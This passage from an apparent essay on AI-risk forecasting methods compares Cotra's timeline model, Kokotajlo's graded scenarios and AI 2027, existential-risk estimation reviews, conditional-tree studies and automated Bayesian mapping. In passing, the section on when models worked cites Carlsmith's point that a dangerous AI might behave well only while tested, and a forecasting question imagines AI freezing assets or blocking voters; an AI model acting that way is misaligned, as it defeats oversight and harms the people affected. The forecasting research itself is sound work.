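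Davidson's version gave 2030 when Crox put in the measured figures. One bad number explains most of the miss, and readers could find it, which could be taken as a success for the model's structure. But Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now expect. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn thought it was overconfident because it treated key inputs as fixed values instead of ranges. Lewis's committee had made a similar complaint about error bounds in 1978. If Cotra had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, the early date might also have looked so strange in 2020 that she would have changed another input.

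### A story instead of a model

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the most worried of Carlsmith's reviewers, published *What 2026 looks like*, a story about the next five years of AI. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on. He didn't give the events probabilities or combine them, and he fully expected the real world to diverge from the story quickly.

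An outside reader graded the entries for 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions Kokotajlo got entirely right fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The grader spent about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. Some predictions, such as "the hype is building", were so vague that almost any year would confirm them. Others were specific. More than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted that AI companies' revenue in 2023 would be enough to recoup training costs within a year or so, and he gave a figure for the largest training run of 2024 that the grader thought about right.

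*Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026) reports an interview in which Kokotajlo graded his own predictions. He had predicted that in 2025 developers would focus more on having models work longer before answering than on making them bigger, and that in 2026 AI assistants would finally become useful. He counts both as successes. He had also expected AI propaganda to split the internet into separate ideological territories by 2026, and thinks he was probably wrong. He expected new chip factories too soon, and he thought assistants would emerge from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but developers used coding, mathematics and web research instead.

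Kokotajlo's story partly depended on Cotra's model, which makes it harder to conclude that the story beat the model. He took his forecast of falling computing costs from her, assuming somewhat faster progress than she did. He also underestimated algorithmic progress, as she had. In his story, better methods cut the computation needed to train a giant model to a tenth of its 2020 level by 2025. Cotra's figure of 30% a year implies a fall by a factor of 3.7 over those five years, while Epoch AI's figure implies a factor of about 240.

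Kokotajlo's estimate of the input that contributed most to the error in Cotra's forecast was much closer to hers than to the true value. This error mattered less to his forecast because few of the events in his story depended on that input. A prediction such as "AI assistants become useful in 2026" can come true for reasons its author didn't foresee, as it did here, whereas a date calculated by multiplying growth rates over decades depends directly on those rates. The two were also answering different questions, since he described the next five years and she estimated the date of something much further off.

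Selection is another problem, because people remember this story for how much of it came true. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop on such stories, and a fair test of the method would grade every story written there. He anticipated part of this objection by inviting critics to produce an equally detailed story they had written in 2021 that had done better.

### AI 2027 and its grades

Kokotajlo, Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published AI 2027 in April 2025. In its story, AI systems take over the work of AI research in 2027 and become vastly superhuman by the end of that year. Unlike the 2021 essay, it came with quantitative models of when AI would reach particular milestones. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they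 began writing.

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
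| Leading AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecast for the coding test overestimated AI performance, whereas the tournament participants had underestimated it on every benchmark they were asked about.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category first. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. To its credit, the group chose the lowest of the three figures. Progress in the length of coding task that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in one of the group's trajectories, but 66% of the pace in its original published graph, which contained an error.

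When the AI Futures Project updated the grading in the summer of 2026, it put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of this may reflect faster progress, but the group had also dropped older predictions, including the coding-test score it had missed badly, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The group said its largest numerical error was on public attention to AI. It also acknowledged that the story had predicted China would merge its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, and that this had apparently not happened.

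The group's 2025 model gave a median of December 2028 for an AI that codes better than any human. Lifland used his judgement to set his own median later, at 2030, because the model might contain mistakes or leave things out. He now thinks his figure looks more accurate than the model's. He also adjusts the group's newer model to a later date, but by less, because he and his colleagues have tested it more thoroughly. Nobody can say for certain whether these adjustments were right until such an AI arrives.

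These three forecasts can't show whether maps or stories work better for AI. They come from a small circle of people who read and borrowed from one another. Kokotajlo worked on two of them, and the forecasters did much of the grading themselves. The errors in the inputs are better evidence than the overall grades, because anyone can check an estimate of spending or algorithmic progress against data, whereas scoring a prediction such as "the hype is building" requires judgment.

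### When the models worked

The engineering models did well when analysts understood the parts and how they fitted together. Rasmussen's team could trace how a stuck valve would affect a cooling system, so it could rank the routes to an accident even though its estimate of the total risk was doubtful. Chips, spending and data centres, the physical side of AI progress, are similarly familiar, and Cotra forecast them well. Analysts don't have this kind of understanding of the steps that matter most in a map of AI catastrophe. Nobody can yet take a large neural network apart and identify which component would have to fail for it to seek power.

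The risk models also needed failure data. Pumps and valves had failed often enough to provide it, and a pump installed this year is much like last year's. AI developers can collect data on minor failures by testing a model thousands of times, but they replace their models every few months, and the figures for one may not apply to the next. Carlsmith's discussion of deception also suggests that a dangerous system might behave well only while people are testing it.

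Analysts improved their models after accidents. They modeled operators better after Three Mile Island, and the loss of two Shuttles helped NASA see how dangerous its early flights had been. AI forecasters already revise their timelines several times a year, and they could revise estimates of smaller accidents in the same way. But a first failure would come too late to correct the estimated probability that a serious accident leads to a permanent loss of human control.

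## What structured estimation costs and what it buys

A probability map can take ten minutes to draw, or several years if it is as detailed as the Reactor Safety Study. Most people who estimate existential risks work alone or in small groups, so they have to decide how much effort a better estimate is worth.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard, covering the collapse of civilisation as well as extinction. About 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or a formal argument.

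They rated ten methods on four criteria: how well a method uses the little evidence there is, how well it handles uncertainty, how useful its results are for policy, and how easily a small research group could apply it. The table includes eight of the ten methods.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Usefulness | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday argument and other analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | Very low | High |
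| Simple models fitted to past events | Low | Low | Low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | Low | High |
| Surveys that average expert opinion | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Structured expert elicitation | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Medium | Low |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | High | Very low |

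The doomsday argument belongs at the top because its versions have produced such different answers. One puts the chance of human extinction within 5,100 years at less than 2.5%, while another puts the chance of extinction within a century at 20%. Beard and colleagues still think such arguments can help people choose a prior. A bad prior does more harm here than in most sciences because there is so little evidence to correct it.

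Estimates from simple models can vary just as much. Two groups estimated the chance that research on dangerous flu strains would start a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of an infection in the laboratory by the chance that it would escape, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Bayesian networks rate well because they can represent common causes, but someone has to supply a probability for every combination of conditions. Nobody had yet used one to study existential risk directly, so the rating is based more on their potential than on results. In structured elicitation, experts follow a set procedure. In the *Delphi* method, for example, they answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise their own answers.

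These ratings are the three authors' informal judgements and do not come from comparing estimates with outcomes. In their opinion, a method with high rigour makes good use of evidence, but it may not have been shown to be accurate.

### Quality and effort

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) replied to the review later that year. He pointed out that the methods rated best for rigour, uncertainty and usefulness were rated worst for ease of use. On this view, people who want a better estimate generally have to do more work.

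The ratings show this pattern, with one clear exception. Giving more weight to experts who do well on test questions is harder than running an ordinary survey, and Beard and colleagues rated it no better on any criterion. Some of the pattern may exist because researchers soon drop methods that are both difficult and bad, so those methods are unlikely to appear in a review.

The three authors accepted that there is a trade-off, but said people in the field could easily improve on both counts. Their original review supports this, since they found that many researchers didn't state how uncertain they were or set out their reasoning, though either would have taken little extra effort. They also thought that breaking a risk into separate threats and judging each in turn might make it easier to reach a final figure. A small probability map like the one Carlsmith published a year later therefore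 takes little effort and improves on a bare opinion, though it is much less rigorous than a full network.

Baum also questioned whether people always need a numerical estimate of the risk. An action that reduces a risk and has no downside is worth taking whatever the size of the risk. Decision-makers are often less interested in the estimate than in what they can learn from the analysis behind it. More modelling is wasted effort if every estimate in the debate is already on the same side of the threshold for acting.

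### Eighteen months of conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has documented in unusual detail how much work one structured method takes. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an effort from May 2022 to October 2023 to find questions about the coming decades whose answers would change people's estimates of extinction from AI. A *conditional tree* is a simple Bayesian network that starts with someone's probability of extinction by 2100 and branches on events that would raise or lower it.

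The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability of extinction, then suggested events that would greatly increase it and were each at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030. They chose the best event and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. Then they repeated this for later dates.

A team of eight turned these ideas into 75 questions with definite answers. One expert had imagined AI taking away many people's control over their own lives. The answer to the resulting question is yes if any of several thresholds is met by 2030. For example, it would be yes if AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or kept at least 5% of its voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

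Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and later about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, including two from forecasting websites. If everyone kept to those times, the interviews and these two rounds took participants about 70 hours in total, not counting the work of writing the questions. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 75 questions would have taken each forecaster 25 hours.

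The quick first round was a poor substitute for the slow one, at least for the experts. To save the experts' time, the researchers had asked five colleagues who knew the experts' views to choose questions for them. For 2030, the colleagues' rankings ran opposite to the experts' own. A question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list came second when the experts rated it. Some of the best questions may therefore be among the 62 that nobody rated carefully.

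### Calculating the value of information

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its value of information, measured as the expected reduction in a person's uncertainty. If she gives extinction a probability *p*, her uncertainty in bits is:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Her uncertainty is 1 bit when *p* is 50% and zero when she is certain either way. To find the value of a question, you calculate her uncertainty after each possible answer, average the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is, and subtract the result from her present uncertainty.

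One superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, but would raise it to 10% if AI locked people out of their assets, elections or other parts of life on the scale described in the question. The forecaster thought there was only a 0.5% chance of that happening.

| | Chance of this answer | Probability of extinction | Uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | – | 0.1% | 0.0114 |
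| It happens | 0.5% | 10% | 0.4690 |
| It doesn't happen | 99.5% | 0.05% | 0.0062 |
| Average after the answer | – | 0.1% | 0.0085 |

The answer is expected to reduce the forecaster's uncertainty by 0.0029 bits, or 25%. A "no" is far more likely than a "yes" and would halve the risk estimate, although a "yes" would leave the forecaster much less certain than before. The question scores highly because futures in which the event happens account for half of the forecaster's total risk. The event has a 0.5% chance of happening and the risk would be 10% if it did, which contributes 0.05% to the total.

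By contrast, an event with a 40% chance of happening might raise the same person's estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to only 0.12%. Learning whether it happened would remove less than 0.2% of their uncertainty, so even a question about an important and likely event can be almost uninformative about extinction.

### Nine times as informative

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = .025). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average eleven times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = .10). The websites' questions included whether AI would pass a particular version of the Turing test and how well it would play chess.

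This comparison included only 13 of the 75 interview questions and ten questions from the websites, and seven or eight superforecasters rated each question. The answer from the forecaster in the example accounts for most of the average score of the top question for 2030. Without that answer, the ratio of nine would fall to about six.

The comparison also favoured the interview questions. The researchers had picked nine of the 13 because they did well in the quick first round with the same superforecasters, the colleagues standing in for the experts, or both. They chose the website questions mainly for their popularity. They drew two more of the 13 at random from the bottom half of the list, and neither scored higher than the best website question. McCaslin and colleagues say it isn't surprising that people who set out to write informative questions did better than websites with other aims.

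The ninefold gain started from a very small number, so it is still small in absolute terms. The interview questions for 2030 would remove an average of about 1.2% of a superforecaster's uncertainty about extinction. The worried experts expected to learn even less from the 2030 questions they rated, about 0.6%, compared with 5.9% from questions resolving between 2040 and 2070. If they are right, many of the most useful answers will come too late to guide decisions in the next few years.

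A question can also score as highly informative without making anyone's forecasts more accurate, because the score depends entirely on the forecaster's own probabilities. For someone who believes that a comet will foretell the end of the world, a question about comets would score very highly. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, or accurate forecasts of any kind several decades ahead.

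The estimates weren't very stable either. When superforecasters considered combinations of the top questions some months later, two of the seven had raised their probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. This raised the group's average to 0.94%, from about 0.25% in the first survey. News about AI or the exercise itself may have changed their minds.

Once the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can ask the participants for new estimates and see whether they change their minds as they said they would. That would show whether people can predict their own reactions, but not whether those reactions are correct.

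### Less visible costs

The number of probabilities a map requires grows quickly as questions are added. In the superforecasters' second exercise, four yes-or-no questions had 16 possible combinations of answers, and each forecaster had to give two probabilities for every combination. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations. The researchers didn't ask the experts to attempt even the four-question version. The extra work did show the combined effect of the warning signs, which separate questions can't. If all four signs appeared, the superforecasters' average estimate would rise almost elevenfold, and if none did, it would fall to about a third.

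The busy experts were also happy to give interviews but much less willing to produce conditional forecasts. Eleven answered three or six questions each in the later survey, so each question had four to six respondents. Fatigue had also affected the institute's 2022 tournament. If the busiest experts drop out first, the final numbers may represent the views of those with the most spare time.

Even experienced forecasters made mistakes with conditional probabilities. Some gave answers that implied a higher probability of extinction and another event both happening than of extinction happening at all. The survey software detected these contradictions and prompted people to revise their answers.

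Once someone publishes a number, others may repeat it without its caveats. Beard and colleagues found that researchers on existential risk often quote weak estimates when better ones exist. They give the example of a widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions that many volcanologists consider pessimistic. Several sources also cite a 2006 working paper for an estimate based on the Great Filter, although the author never published the paper and no copy is available online.

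Researchers who publish estimates also have reasons to leave out the caveats. Beard and colleagues think researchers fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look less credible, and that explaining their reasoning will help others find mistakes. One researcher who estimated the risk of nuclear war said openly that he selected his evidence to avoid seeming alarmist. He multiplied the probabilities of four events to get a single figure, so a reader who saw only that figure would not know he had deliberately kept it low.

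The fault-tree experiments suggest that filling in a map can also distract people from asking what it leaves out. Precise questions add to this problem by excluding cases that fall just short of a threshold. A system that froze the assets of 0.9% of a population would not count under the question about lockouts, though it might worry the expert who suggested that question.

The interviews, however, brought out ideas that forecasting websites lacked. One member of the team compared 31 of the experts' ideas about making AI safe with the questions already on those websites. Seventeen were mostly or entirely missing, and only two were mostly or entirely covered. These are one person's ratings, but several experts also said the interviews had made them think in new ways. The new ideas came from conversation, before anyone had calculated a score, so a group with only a few hours may do better to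 spend most of them looking for missing considerations and put numbers on a few at the end.

### The cost of arguing in prose

Informal debate seems to take little time partly because nobody counts the hours. People can argue for years about whether AI is dangerous without finding out whether they disagree about how soon it will arrive, how hard it will be to control, or what "dangerous" means.

Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim got past a similar obstacle with specialists in infectious disease. He wanted their estimates of the chance that a natural disease would kill a billion people, but they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then what properties such a disease would need. Most eventually gave useful and fairly similar answers. One still thought it impossible, but could now explain that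 he or she expected public health measures always to stop such a pandemic in time, which is a claim other people can examine. Manheim achieved this largely by asking good questions, which someone can also do in an ordinary argument.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a forum post on work done in 2023 and 2024, recommends a more formal way to find such disagreements. You start with a rough probability and then ask what would change it. In the post's example, someone starts at 10%, considers one related event, and moves to 13%. That figure would result if the event had a 20% chance of happening, and the outcome had a probability of 45% with the event and 5% without it. A second person does the same with the events she considers important, and the two compare their probability trees.

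The post also warns that people may divide the world in different ways. One person may think that a single factor, such as the competence of institutions, determines how a government will handle every crisis. Another may judge each crisis separately. If both use the same tree, one of them will find half of its questions redundant. The post suggests that they should put their own probabilities on each other's trees and discuss the differences. This would avoid some of the trouble that Carlsmith's reviewers had with his premises, though it requires each person to fill in two maps.

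The 13% in the example isn't necessarily better than the 10%. The post treats such inconsistencies as a sign that a question is informative, and its formula doesn't correct for them. Suppose a person says 10%, then thinks again and says 13% both if the event happens and if it doesn't. The event makes no difference to the person's estimate, but the formula would still give the question about 1.4% of the maximum score, slightly more than the average interview question for 2030 in the conditional trees study. A measure like this can therefore count a change of mind as evidence. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this problem by asking people to correct inconsistent answers.

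### Automating the work

McCaslin and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the work involved, including shorter interviews, one or two questions from each, and help from language models. Model-written questions were tried at least once, at a forecasting conference in 2023. Half of the people in a session wrote questions that would help predict what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050. The other half rated these questions alongside others from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. On average, they found the model's questions more informative. The trial was very small, according to the forum post that reports it, and the ratings again measured what people expected to learn, not what made them more accurate. Bosse and colleagues did measure accuracy in a 2026 experiment with AI-written subquestions, and found a modest gain.

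Language models can also turn existing prose into maps. In his master's thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tries to automate the kind of modelling that the MTAIR project did by hand. His software first prompts a language model to list an argument's claims and identify which claims influence others. A person can check this structure before the model adds probabilities and the software builds a Bayesian network.

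For comparison, Meyer had two people experienced in formal logic map a paper on the risks from near-term AI by hand. Each worked independently for four to six hours, while the software took under two minutes. They agreed closely on the main causes and how they were connected, but their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. Meyer thought a reasonable reader could assign any probability from 40% to 70% to the paper's statement that AI "may intensify cyber warfare".

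Over three such steps, that range would put the combined probability anywhere from 6.4% to 34%, and either figure would be a faithful reading of the same prose. The author never gave a number, so the software has to supply one, and a reader who sees only the finished network may think the author chose it.

Meyer has not systematically measured how often his software gets an argument right, and he leaves comprehensive validation for future work. He reports that it found the main causal chain in Carlsmith's report and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings. He suggests that the software would be useful if it got perhaps 70 to 80% of an argument's structure right. He also expects it to miss connections that an author implies without stating. For example, if a sentence says that alignment may be possible but that commercial pressure could undermine it, the software might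 record two separate claims and omit the link between them.

Some of these failures could be useful, because Meyer found that the software often performed poorly where the original text was ambiguous. An author could run a draft through it to find claims that aren't clearly connected. But anyone who wants to rely on the resulting map has to check it against the text, which takes some of the time saved.

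Meyer's example of policy analysis shows how easily such a map can produce false precision. He supposes that compulsory safety certification would be 80 to 90% effective at stopping companies from releasing misaligned AI. In his version of Carlsmith's model, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to about 1.2%, and he offers "75%±15%" as an example of a result that could replace vague claims about regulation. Nearly all of that reduction comes from the assumed effectiveness of certification, which he estimated by analogy with regulation in other fields. It could take years to find out whether certification would work that well, even though the software can calculate the consequences of his guess in seconds.
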